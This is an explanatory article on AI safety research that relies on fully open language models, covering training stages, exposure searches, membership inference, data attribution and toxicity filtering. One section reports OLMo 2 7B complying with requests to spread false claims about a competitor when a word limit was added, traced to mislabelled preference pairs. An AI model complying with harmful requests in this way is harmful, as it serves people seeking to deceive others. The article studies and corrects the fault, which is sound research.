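# Safety research enabled by language models with fully open training data

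## What fully open training data is and what it lets researchers test

A fully open language model is one whose developers publish its training data, training code and intermediate copies as well as the finished model. Most developers publish much less. Researchers use the few fully open models to study AI safety because many claims about safety are claims about data, such as that toxic text makes a model toxic, that a model trained without hazardous text will lack the knowledge in it, or that a later procedure can remove what a model learned in training. Access to the data lets researchers test these claims, which they would otherwise mostly have to guess at. The best-known family of fully open models is OLMo (for "open language model"), from the Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, a non-profit research institute in the United States.

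### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. The predictions depend on numbers called weights, or parameters, and a "7B" model has about seven billion of them. During training, the model predicts each token of a passage from the tokens before it, and the training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of these corrections, the model can continue almost any kind of text.

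Developers train language models in stages, with different text at each. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents these stages for the latest main generation of the OLMo family.

| Stage | Dataset | Amount of text | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Dolma 3 Mix | 5.9 trillion tokens | Web pages, academic PDFs, program code |
| Midtraining | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix | 100 billion tokens | Mathematics, code, questions and answers, instructions, worked reasoning, selected web pages |
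| Long-context extension | Dolma 3 Longmino Mix | 50 billion tokens (7B model) or 100 billion (32B model) | Long documents mixed with midtraining text |
| Post-training | Dolci | Separate sets for each technique | Example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, problems to solve |

Pretraining takes most of the time and computing power and gives the model its general command of language and facts. Midtraining is a short stage on selected text, which Ai2 used to strengthen particular skills. These stages, including the brief extension to long documents, produce a base model, which continues text and does little else. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, a European research consortium's announcement of a base model, warns that the model has "no refusal behaviour or conversational ability".

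Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Ai2 used three techniques for Olmo 3. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of answers, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. Post-training can involve many intermediate models. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) traces one released model back through a graph of 14 post-trained models and 15 connections, picked from more than 100 models that the team had made.

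At regular intervals during training, the program saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a complete model that a researcher can query or train further in a different way.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer their main models only through an online service, where outside researchers can send text and read the output. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, examine the activity inside the model and continue its training, but the original training data stays private. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek models are open-weight. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) makes the same distinctions and adds that openness is a spectrum, since NVIDIA, for example, publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron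 models.

People commonly call any downloadable model "open source", whether or not its training data is public. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition maintained by the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for software licences. None came with the description of its training data that the definition requires.

The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry, an outside assessment of Olmo 3.1 32B Think, found that the base model's training data is published and its use documented. It also found that the post-training data, both sets of weights and the code are available, all under a permissive licence.

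Prelude 9B is harder to classify. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) reports that OpenEuroLLM released the model on 2 December 2026 with weights, checkpoints, code, logs and the data for the main training phase. The data for the final phase, known as annealing, was still in preparation, and until it appears the finished model is not fully open in the strict sense. But OpenEuroLLM also published the checkpoint from before annealing, which has a complete training record, so researchers who need to know everything a model trained on can use that checkpoint.

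### The OLMo family and its relatives

Ai2 released the first OLMo models in February 2024, together with their training corpus, Dolma. OLMo 2 followed that November. Ai2's *Language models* page lists it in four sizes, from 1B to 32B, with up to 5 trillion training tokens for the 7B and 13B models and up to 6 trillion for the largest. Olmo 3 (Ai2 changed the capitalization) came out in November 2025 at 7B and 32B, and an improved 32B version, Olmo 3.1, came out in December. Both sizes are available as a base model, a "Think" model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and an "Instruct" model that answers directly.

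The newest members are five base models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, which Ai2 released on 30 November 2026 with *Introducing Olmicro*. Ai2 used the same recipe for all five and published 1,707 checkpoints. A larger generation is on its way. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes new training software as one of the core systems behind "the next generation of Olmo".

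Safety researchers also work with several other fully open families. EleutherAI, a research collective, published Pythia in 2023, a set of models in a range of sizes with many checkpoints. It became a standard tool for studying how models memorise text, but it is now dated. Ai2 reports that the largest Pythia model scores at about chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Apertus, a Swiss public project, has models with 8B and 70B parameters, and the LLM360 group's K2-V2 has 70B. Marin began at Stanford and now belongs to Open Athena, a non-profit-funded laboratory that shares its work publicly as it happens. For Marin's largest run, the team put the architecture, the data and a prediction of the model's error online, according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026).

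That run has changed the upper end of the range. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the model has 535 billion parameters, uses 23 billion of them for each token, and finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens on 5 November 2026. A week earlier, Open Athena had released Snowball, a smaller related model with 67 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens. Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Fully open models therefore still lag somewhat behind the field, but they are now capable enough for serious work.

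### Three kinds of study

Published data permits three kinds of study, and they differ in what they can prove.

The simplest test is to look a text up in the corpus. With a fully open model, a researcher can find out whether it trained on a particular exam question, novel or set of instructions for making a poison, provided they search the right data. For Olmo 3, Ai2 published both a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and the mix of 5.9 trillion tokens drawn from it. The mix leaves out much of the pool and repeats some of the rest. Ettinger and colleagues give an illustrative case in which the worst 40% of the documents are dropped and the best 5% appear seven times. Ai2 also stopped pretraining the 32B model at 5.5 trillion tokens, before it had finished its planned single pass through the mix. Finding a document in the pool therefore shows only that Ai2 considered it. To learn whether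 the model trained on it, and how often, a researcher has to check the mix and the record of the training run.

Researchers can also track a behaviour across checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in training. They put the same questions to each checkpoint and note when an ability or unwanted behaviour first appears. They can date its appearance more precisely when the checkpoints are closer together, and Ai2 saved most Olmicro checkpoints 1,000 training steps apart. A model's scores partway through training also depend heavily on the learning rate, the size of the correction that the training program makes at each step, so a change in score may reflect the learning rate more than the training text. To evaluate the 7B model fairly during pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero on side branches and tested the results. This took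 too much compute for the 32B model, so they averaged the weights of four neighbouring checkpoints instead.

The controlled pretraining experiment is the most demanding of the three. Researchers train two or more models from scratch with the same architecture, settings and amount of text, varying only a chosen part of the data. Any difference in behaviour beyond the ordinary variation between runs must come from that part.

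An invented example shows why the experiment is worth running. Suppose that a model advises people to clean the bathroom with a mixture of bleach and vinegar, which gives off poisonous chlorine gas. A search of the corpus finds 400 forum posts with exactly this advice, and the checkpoints show that the model began giving it about a third of the way through training. The model may have learned the advice from those posts, or it might have combined two common tips, since the same corpus contains many thousands of pages that recommend vinegar for cleaning and many thousands that recommend bleach. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because developers usually shuffle pretraining text, so the model sees the posts, the vinegar pages and the bleach pages gradually and over the same period.

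Researchers can then train the model twice, once on the original corpus and once on a corpus in which 400 harmless forum posts of the same length replace the bad ones. If the second model still recommends the mixture, the posts were not needed to produce the advice. If it stops, and the result holds when the researchers repeat both runs with different random starting weights, the posts caused the difference. They need to repeat the runs because two runs on identical data can also produce different results. They replace the posts rather than delete them because deletion would leave the second model with less text, and a larger deletion could change its behaviour for that reason alone. They also need to search the second corpus for reworded copies of the posts, since any left in would spoil the comparison.

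Strictly, the results of such an experiment apply only to models of that size and training recipe. Most of these models are small because training is expensive. Ai2 publishes a 150-billion-token sample of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix for researchers who cannot afford to train on the full mix.

### Experiments that start from a checkpoint

Researchers can go beyond observation with experiments that take less compute than full retraining. Ai2 points out that with checkpoints and code, researchers can branch off from one point in training and compare two recipes under matched conditions. Ai2 chose much of its own midtraining data this way. Ettinger and colleagues used a method they call a microanneal. They continued training on 5 billion tokens from a candidate dataset mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared the result with a branch trained on 10 billion tokens of web text only.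 One candidate, a set of multiple-choice questions made from Reddit discussions, raised the MMLU score by 3 points over the web-only branch.

This figure is informative because it can be compared with the web-only branch. For their mathematics datasets, Ettinger and colleagues report gains only over the model before the extra training. With one dataset, the score on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, rose by 38.2 points. More web text alone is unlikely to produce a gain that large, but without a second branch nobody can tell how much of it came from the dataset and how much from further training in general.

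The same approach works in post-training. Ai2 describes a project in which the interpretability company Goodfire linked a rise in Olmo's compliance with harmful requests to individual preference pairs in Dolci. Goodfire then tested the link experimentally by changing the data and measuring the effect against Ai2's official checkpoints.

Because all branches share the same past, branching can show what added text does but not what the model would have been like without text it has already been trained on. Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty of Georgia Tech ran into this limit when they traced Olmo 3's social reasoning to its sources, work described in Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*. They first estimated statistically which kinds of document most influenced the model's answers, and found that literature was most closely tied to social reasoning. To check for a causal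 link without retraining, they had the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents. Its score on a social-reasoning test fell further than when it unlearned randomly chosen literary documents. The random comparison makes this good evidence, but it is weaker than a controlled pretraining experiment because it assumes that unlearning really undoes a document's effect, which is disputed.

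### Why open weights are not enough

Researchers cannot fully carry out any of these studies on a model that is only open-weight. Nobody outside the company can search the training data for a text. Researchers can prompt the model with the opening of a document, and if it supplies the rest, that is strong evidence that the document was in the training data. If it doesn't, that shows little, since models do not reproduce most of what they train on. The checkpoints are usually missing as well. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B does not even have a released base model, so outsiders cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. They also cannot run controlled pretraining experiments on the model's own data. They can train the model further on added text and observe the effects, which is useful, but they cannot repeat its pretraining with something left out.

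Hidden training data can also distort the results of experiments that don't appear to be about training data. Several groups studied reinforcement learning on open-weight models and found that rewards unrelated to the right answer raised test scores as much as correct rewards did. Ettinger and colleagues point to contamination as one cause. If the midtraining data already contained the test, almost any further training might lead the model to produce the answers. Outside researchers cannot check this when the midtraining data is secret. To rule out this explanation in experiments on Olmo 3, Ai2 released a reinforcement-learning dataset from which it had removed overlaps with the pretraining and midtraining data.

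A controlled pretraining experiment needs a published corpus and working code more than a finished model. Releasing the whole chain, from corpus to finished model, also gives researchers a tested recipe to vary and an official result to compare with.

### Text written by other models

Even a fully open model depends indirectly on training data that outsiders cannot inspect. Much of the selected text in the later stages is synthetic, which mostly means that another language model wrote or rewrote it. In the Olmo 3 midtraining mix, the sources that Ettinger and colleagues label as synthetic make up about 57.5 billion of the 100 billion tokens. That total includes 5 billion tokens from Flan, a collection of older datasets recast as instructions, but most of the rest came from models. Alibaba's Qwen models rewrote mathematical web pages and composed questions about Wikipedia passages, OpenAI's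 GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into quiz questions, and Google's Gemini wrote the reasoning in a smaller set. None of these companies publishes its models' training data in full.

The 57.5 billion tokens of machine-written text equal about 1% of the nearly 6 trillion tokens of pretraining text, which Ettinger and colleagues describe as natural. That share understates the importance of the machine-written text, because Ai2 chose it for its effect on the model's abilities and placed it near the end of base training. The post-training data contains more machine-written text, and web pages gathered in recent years also include some that is unlabeled.

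The synthetic text is public, so researchers can search it and train a second model without it to learn how it affects Olmo, but they cannot find out where its contents came from. Suppose a filter had removed every page on some hazardous subject from the web text. A model whose own training data included such pages could reintroduce the knowledge when it wrote quiz questions, in new words that a search for the original pages would miss. Similarly, if Olmo picked up a habit of reasoning from Gemini's worked answers, researchers can trace it to those answers but no further.

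## Exposure: what a model saw, and which examples caused a behaviour

A model was exposed to a text if the text, or a near copy, was in its training data. Exposure is a fact about the data, so a researcher who has the corpus can establish it without running the model. It does not guarantee that the model memorized the text, knows what it says, or behaves differently because of it.

Suppose a corpus contains a local newspaper's report on a bridge collapse. A model has memorised the report if it can reproduce the wording, for instance by continuing it correctly from the opening lines. It has knowledge of the content if it can use it, for instance to explain in other words why the bridge fell. The report has influence on an answer if a model trained without it would answer differently. If forty other newspapers covered the collapse, a model might explain the cause the same way without this report,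 in which case the report has no influence on that explanation. The report might also influence answers about other bridges, by making the model slightly more likely to attribute any collapse to corrosion, even if the model cannot reproduce any of the report.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) gives an example of exposure with little visible effect. In a sample of OLMo's fine-tuning and preference data, 5% to 8% of the examples contained mathematics, yet the model solved only 8.5% of the GSM8K word problems, compared with 80.6% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Having relevant text in the data was therefore not enough for OLMo to do well on these problems. The comparison with Llama cannot explain OLMo's low score, because nobody outside Meta knows how much mathematics Llama trained on.

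### What counts as the same text

To search for exposure, a researcher needs a rule for when two texts are the same. Most rules use n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) counts a passage as part of the training data if the passage shares at least one n-gram with that data.

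The choice of n matters most for quoted fragments. A review that quotes one sentence of a novel exposes the model to only that sentence, but a search with a small n would report the whole novel as seen because of the quotation, or even because of a stock phrase. A search with a large n would miss a pirated copy in which someone had changed a word in every line.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed how much an exact search can miss. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word from the first 25 tokens. After they deleted every exact copy of those passages and trained again, the new models still completed about 40% of them. When they also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Some of the passages that the models could still complete had near duplicates elsewhere in the corpus,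 and others were counting sequences or similar patterns that a model can continue without having seen them. Completing a passage is therefore good evidence of exposure only if the passage is long and hard to predict.

Near copies of a text also make a model memorise it more. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted artificial sequences in training data and tested how well the model's behaviour revealed their presence. It reported results as AUC, the probability that a text from the training data scores higher than one from outside it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten exact copies gave an AUC of 0.90 and a single copy gave 0.59. Ten copies with about a third of their tokens replaced still gave 0.68.

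String matching misses almost all paraphrases of test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its earlier training data for items that pose the same task as a test question, or a broader one, in different words. They ranked items by similarity of meaning and had a language model judge the closest candidates. They found at least one duplicate of this kind for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of CodeForces programming contest problems. Ai2's procedure for removing test questions would have caught 5.8% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones.

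The MBPP figure is partly due to the broad definition. One exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain one. But paraphrases do affect scores. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by as much on the other half, whose questions had not appeared in any form. Training on the most similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed accuracy. The gain on unseen questions cannot come from memorization, so neither an exact search nor a test of recall would reveal this kind of influence.

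A translation shares almost no word sequences with its original, so it exposes a model to the content but not the wording. Researchers should count translations when asking whether a model has met the instructions for making a poison, but not when asking whether it can leak a private letter word for word. The nearest measurement is of a change of format. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, trained a model on the LaTeX source of scientific papers and then tested it on text extracted from the PDFs. Training made the PDF text more probable, but only by about 35% as much as the LaTeX, with a wide margin of error (10% to 53%). A translation changes far more than the format, so less of the effect would presumably carry over.

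A model was not exposed to text in the released pool that the final mix never sampled, unless the mix contains a near copy. The released Olmo 3 mix lists a document even if the training run used only one token of it, so the model may not have seen all of a listed document. The unsampled text makes a good control group because it comes from the same sources as the training text and researchers can check that the model never saw it.

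### Searching trillions of tokens

OlmoTrace, a tool in Ai2's public chat site, finds exact matches between a model's answers and its training data. It searches all the training data of the model in use, which for OLMo 2 32B means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). Scanning all of that for each answer would take far too long, so the tool uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. The sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase side by side, and the program finds them by repeatedly halving the range to search.

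For each position in the answer, the program finds the longest run of words that also occurs in the training data. It drops runs that lie inside longer ones, then keeps one run for every 20 tokens of the answer, favouring long runs with rare words. An answer of average length yields 23 runs. The program fetches up to ten training documents that contain each one, and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the whole conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds.

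The matches are often only loosely related to the answer. A human judge rated their relevance from 0 to 3, giving the top document an average of 1.90 and the top five an average of 1.43, though the team later adjusted the settings. Exact matching also works poorly when someone has edited the source. In preliminary tests for *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming the variables in code split the match into short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

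Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat a retrieved document as the cause of an answer. A match shows that the model was exposed to a phrase, but not whether the phrase influenced the answer. In one of their examples, OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool finds those words in several documents. The model would very likely have written the same sentence if Ai2 had left out any one of them. It might have done so even if Ai2 had left them all out, by learning the date from pages that phrase it differently.

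### Guessing exposure from the model's behaviour

Researchers without access to the corpus can only infer exposure from how a model responds to a text, which is called membership inference. Most methods start from the probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens, because training on a text raises them. But predictable prose gets high probabilities whether or not the model was trained on it.

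To score a method, researchers need texts known to be in the training data and comparable texts known to be outside it. Early benchmarks sorted texts by date, for example by treating Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as seen and pages from after 2023 as unseen. The two groups differ in subject and vocabulary, and simple classifiers without access to the model told them apart better than the published methods did. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method can detect what a model was trained on.

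With a fully open model, researchers can match seen and unseen texts much more closely. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMo 2's training texts with unseen texts from the same sources, matched on vocabulary and, where possible, on quality and date. A classifier that used only the words did no better than chance, as expected for well-matched groups. Of 18 membership-inference methods, the best reached an average AUC of only 0.68. *CheckMIABench* (2026) used another cleaned set of seen and unseen texts and reports an AUC of 0.505 for a basic method applied to the first OLMo 7B.

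Banaei and colleagues went further and randomised which texts the model saw. They matched documents in 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, then picked one from each pair at random. They repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining of OLMo 2 1B using Ai2's own data in Ai2's order, but replaced small parts of it with the selected documents. The control was Ai2's released model, which had the same midtraining without the insertions.

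A single exposure had a clear effect on average. In 85% of 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner. Methods that used only the new model could barely detect this effect, with a best AUC of 0.566. Methods that compared the new model with one that had not trained on the documents did better, but their performance depended heavily on how similar the two models were.

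| Comparison model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint from before midtraining | 0.603 | 87 |
| An Ai2 run on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The control, identical except for the insertions | 0.767 | 13 |

The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the data, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Error rates are much higher for a single document. Even with the control for comparison, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents detected only 3.8% of the seen ones. At those rates, if one candidate in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be flagged wrongly. A refined statistic raised the detection rate to 8.8%. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer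 network Stack Exchange, they detected 52% of the seen posts.

Repetition makes detection much easier. With eight copies of a paper in the data, the method caught 79% at the same false-alarm rate, though that estimate rests on only about 100 pairs. About 89% of the average effect remained after Ai2's full post-training recipe.

The experiment also showed how an audit of a collection can produce a false positive. Papers from the research archive arXiv that the team had never inserted also became more probable, because the model had trained on thousands of similar papers. This gain was almost twice as large as the effect of inserting a particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. The sample of 13 pairs is enough only when the unseen texts closely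 resemble the suspected ones. These figures come from one small model and one midtraining run, and larger models may behave differently.

### Estimating which examples had influence

Data attribution aims to find the training examples that caused a given output. The direct method is to retrain without an example and see what changes, but nobody can do this for each of billions of documents. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to confirm its attributions by retraining.

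Influence functions estimate the result of retraining from a single finished model. They use the gradient of the loss, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text and the gradient says how that loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Giving a little more weight to a training example m would shift the model's weights roughly in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(m). Here ∇L(m) is the gradient for the example, and H, the Hessian, describes how the gradients themselves change as the weights move. The effect on the loss for some output q is then

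change in L(q) ≈ −∇L(q) · H⁻¹∇L(m)

for each unit of added weight. A negative number means that the example made the output more probable, so removing it should make the output less probable. Put simply, an example has high influence if learning from it moves the weights in the same direction as learning the output itself would.

For a model with eight billion parameters, H would have 64 quintillion entries, so every practical method approximates it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compressed each gradient to about 65,000 numbers. The index for their corpus of 365 million passages still took up 87 terabytes.

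They used it to estimate which training passages influenced an 8B model's answers to factual questions. An ordinary keyword search was much better at finding passages that state the fact. But training the model for one more step on a passage chosen by estimated influence raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 for a passage from the keyword search. Many influential passages never mention the fact. For the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor in California with the same first name, from which the model could have learned that the name is Ethiopian. The extra training step is an imperfect test because it measures what a passage adds to a finished model, and a passage that taught the fact early in training may have nothing left to add.

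Influence estimates are open to doubt. The formula assumes a small change to a model that has reached a minimum of its loss, which real training runs rarely reach. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data. Retraining is also noisy, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that gradient methods beat keyword search on some benchmarks but not on others. A high score may also reflect an incidental feature that the example shares with the output. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes checking for this by training one model with a set of examples and another without it. If the comparison confirms that the set taught the model a property, researchers can test whether influence functions pick out those examples.

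Methods that use less computation compare activations, the numbers a model produces internally as it processes a text. A researcher finds the direction in which the activations move when the model shows some behaviour, then looks for training examples whose activations move in the same direction. *Concept Influence*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that efficient approximations of this general kind did about as well as influence functions in many settings. These methods measure only resemblance, so a researcher still has to test whether changing the chosen examples changes the model.

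### A harmful habit traced to preference data

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri carried out that test in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), using a fault that had arisen by accident in OLMo 2 7B. The model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the same request set a limit of 50 words. The fault appeared during preference tuning, since the checkpoint from just before that stage refused both requests.

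Xiao and Aranguri first built a probe, a direction in the model's activations that represents the fault. They generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that the earlier checkpoint refused and the preference-tuned model complied with only when an instruction about length or format was added. For each request, they ran the harmful answer and the earlier checkpoint's refusal through the earlier checkpoint and took the difference between their average activations. The probe was the average of the 150 differences. Adding it to the earlier checkpoint's activations made that checkpoint comply too, but again only when the request included a formatting instruction.

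They then scored all 378,000 preference pairs in the same way, subtracting the rejected answer's activations from the accepted answer's and measuring how closely the difference aligned with the probe. In the five highest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer complied with a crude or offensive request, mostly for comic or sexual stories, and the rejected answer refused. None of the five concerned false claims about competitors, so a search for text resembling the bad output would have missed them.

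To test for a cause, Xiao and Aranguri changed the data and repeated the preference tuning from the earlier checkpoint. They measured harmful answers on 120 separate requests from real chat logs, with 100 answers to each. Removing the 30,000 top-scoring pairs, about 8% of the data, cut the rate of harmful answers by 63% compared with retraining on the full set. Keeping those pairs but swapping the accepted and rejected labels cut it by 78%, but slightly reduced mathematics performance. The larger effect makes sense, since training on swapped pairs teaches the model to refuse.

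The labels were probably wrong because of how Ai2 made the dataset. Twenty language models supplied the answers, GPT-4o graded them, and the top-graded answer became the accepted one. A grader that rewards following instructions may score a harmful answer of the right length above a refusal. Xiao and Aranguri also dropped every pair containing an answer from any of four suspect models, and harmful answers fell by 84%, the best result among several ways of choosing the four. If the twenty models contributed equally, this discarded over a third of the data, so the result provides less evidence about particular examples.

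For comparison, they also ranked the pairs with a gradient-based method and with a language model that judged how toxic each answer was. The probe worked better than both when they removed 30,000 pairs, but worse at the smallest removal they tried. Once built, the probe cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the language model.

The retraining results are strong evidence that the chosen pairs together caused much of the fault. They do not show that each of the 30,000 contributed, and more than a third of the harmful answers remained after the removal. The main test used requests in the same format in which the researchers first noticed the problem, and they tried more varied instructions on only ten prompts. Both kinds of change also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. The fault is stronger in OLMo 2 32B, but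 the retraining experiments covered only the 7B model. The approach suits faults that come from a limited set of examples. If the base model already has the habit, or examples of it are spread thinly through the whole dataset, there may be no such set to remove.

In later work on Dolci, Goodfire analysed about 260,000 preference pairs to predict what preference tuning would change before running it in full. It found a similar rise in harmful compliance. According to Ai2, the analysis also showed that the model became more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish, a change no one had a test for.

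## Toxic text: whether removing it makes a model safer

Goodfire traced a harmful behaviour to preference data, which is used late in training. Developers who want a safer model usually remove toxic text earlier, before pretraining. A model learns to continue the kind of text it trains on, so a model trained on fewer insults should write fewer. Experiments support this for base models, but they also show that a model trained without toxic text is worse at recognising it. Some suggest that such a model is also harder to make safe in post-training.

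### What counts as toxic

Most of this research measures toxicity with the Perspective API, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It takes a short text and returns a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make people leave a discussion". Annotators labelled online comments, and Jigsaw trained a classifier to predict their labels. The score is the classifier's confidence, so a text that scores 0.9 is not three times as toxic as one that scores 0.3. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool and finds that researchers often pick their own threshold for calling a text toxic and do not always report it.

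To measure how toxic a model's writing is, researchers have it continue a text and score the continuation. RealToxicityPrompts supplies unfinished passages from web pages that tend to draw toxic continuations from a language model. ToxiGen is a set of machine-written statements about 13 demographic groups, such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. Some are harmless and others are hateful, often by implication and without slurs. People have rated the statements, so researchers can also use them to test whether a model recognises toxicity.

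Producing toxic text and recognising it are separate abilities. A model produces toxic text if it tends to continue "The new neighbours are" with an insult, and recognises it if it can tell that a finished sentence is insulting. A forum that uses a language model to screen comments needs the model only to recognise insults.

Perspective has known faults. It scores each text without its context and uses only the first 501 characters. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective flags African-American English too often and regularly misses implied hatred. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without announcing every change. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) showed that scoring the same models at different times can lead to different conclusions.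 Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the experiments below with the original scorer. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million existing texts, but these don't cover a new model's output.

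### What filtering costs a base model

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two public corpora: C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and the Pile, which combines web pages with books, code, academic papers and other sources. To filter out toxic text, they scored the documents with Perspective and dropped those above a threshold, which they varied from 0.95 down to 0.3. They also tried an inverse filter that dropped the least toxic documents.

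The models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxic text. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on labelled examples before testing recognition, but this did not make up for the text filtered out of pretraining. The models trained with the inverse filter were the best at recognising toxic text on every dataset.

Filtering also affected answers to questions that had nothing to do with toxicity. For the models trained on C4, average scores across a range of question-answering tests changed as follows:

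| Documents removed | Text kept | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| The least toxic documents | 92% | +1.7% |

Longpre and colleagues suggest that the losses may come from having less text to train on. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because dropping the least toxic 8% raised the average, and so did a separate quality filter that removed 27% of the text. A toxicity filter is also likely to discard good prose along with abuse, since books in the Pile contained the most profanity and sexual content but also scored high on quality.

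The evidence that filtering reduces toxic output is partly circular, because Perspective was used both to select the documents to remove and to score what the models wrote. If Perspective misclassifies a dialect as abusive, filtering out that dialect will make the model appear less toxic. The recognition results are less exposed to this problem because they come from separate datasets with their own labels.

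### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output before any safety training, but most people use models after post-training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether toxic pretraining text might make a model easier to detoxify at that later stage. They trained models with the OLMo-1B architecture from scratch on C4, which served as clean text, and added posts from 4chan's politics board, an anonymous forum notorious for racist and sexist abuse.

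Li and colleagues varied the share of 4chan text in the training data from 0% to 25%, in steps of five percentage points. They trained two models at each level, with different random seeds, and each run took less than 12 hours on 16 graphics processors. They kept the amount of C4 constant so that no model would do worse for lack of clean text. Models with more 4chan text were therefore also trained on more text in total, from 20.1 billion tokens at 0% to 25.7 billion at 25%.

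The extra training probably has little effect on general ability. Models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored between 31.2% and 32.8% on the MMLU exam at every dose of toxic text. Li and colleagues did not report this comparison for the detoxification results.

### Entanglement

Their explanation for why toxic text might help starts with how a model stores concepts. A model's activations at each token form a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers have found that many features of text, such as language or tone, correspond to directions in this space. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. This is called superposition. If the direction for toxicity lies close to the direction for, say, medical language, then pushing the activations away from toxicity also disturbs what the model writes about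 medicine.

Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature i as

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

where v(i) is the feature's direction, written as a vector of length 1. The product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. Entanglement is therefore 0 if a feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as another. The formula takes the absolute value because a push away from one feature is also a push towards anything in the opposite direction.

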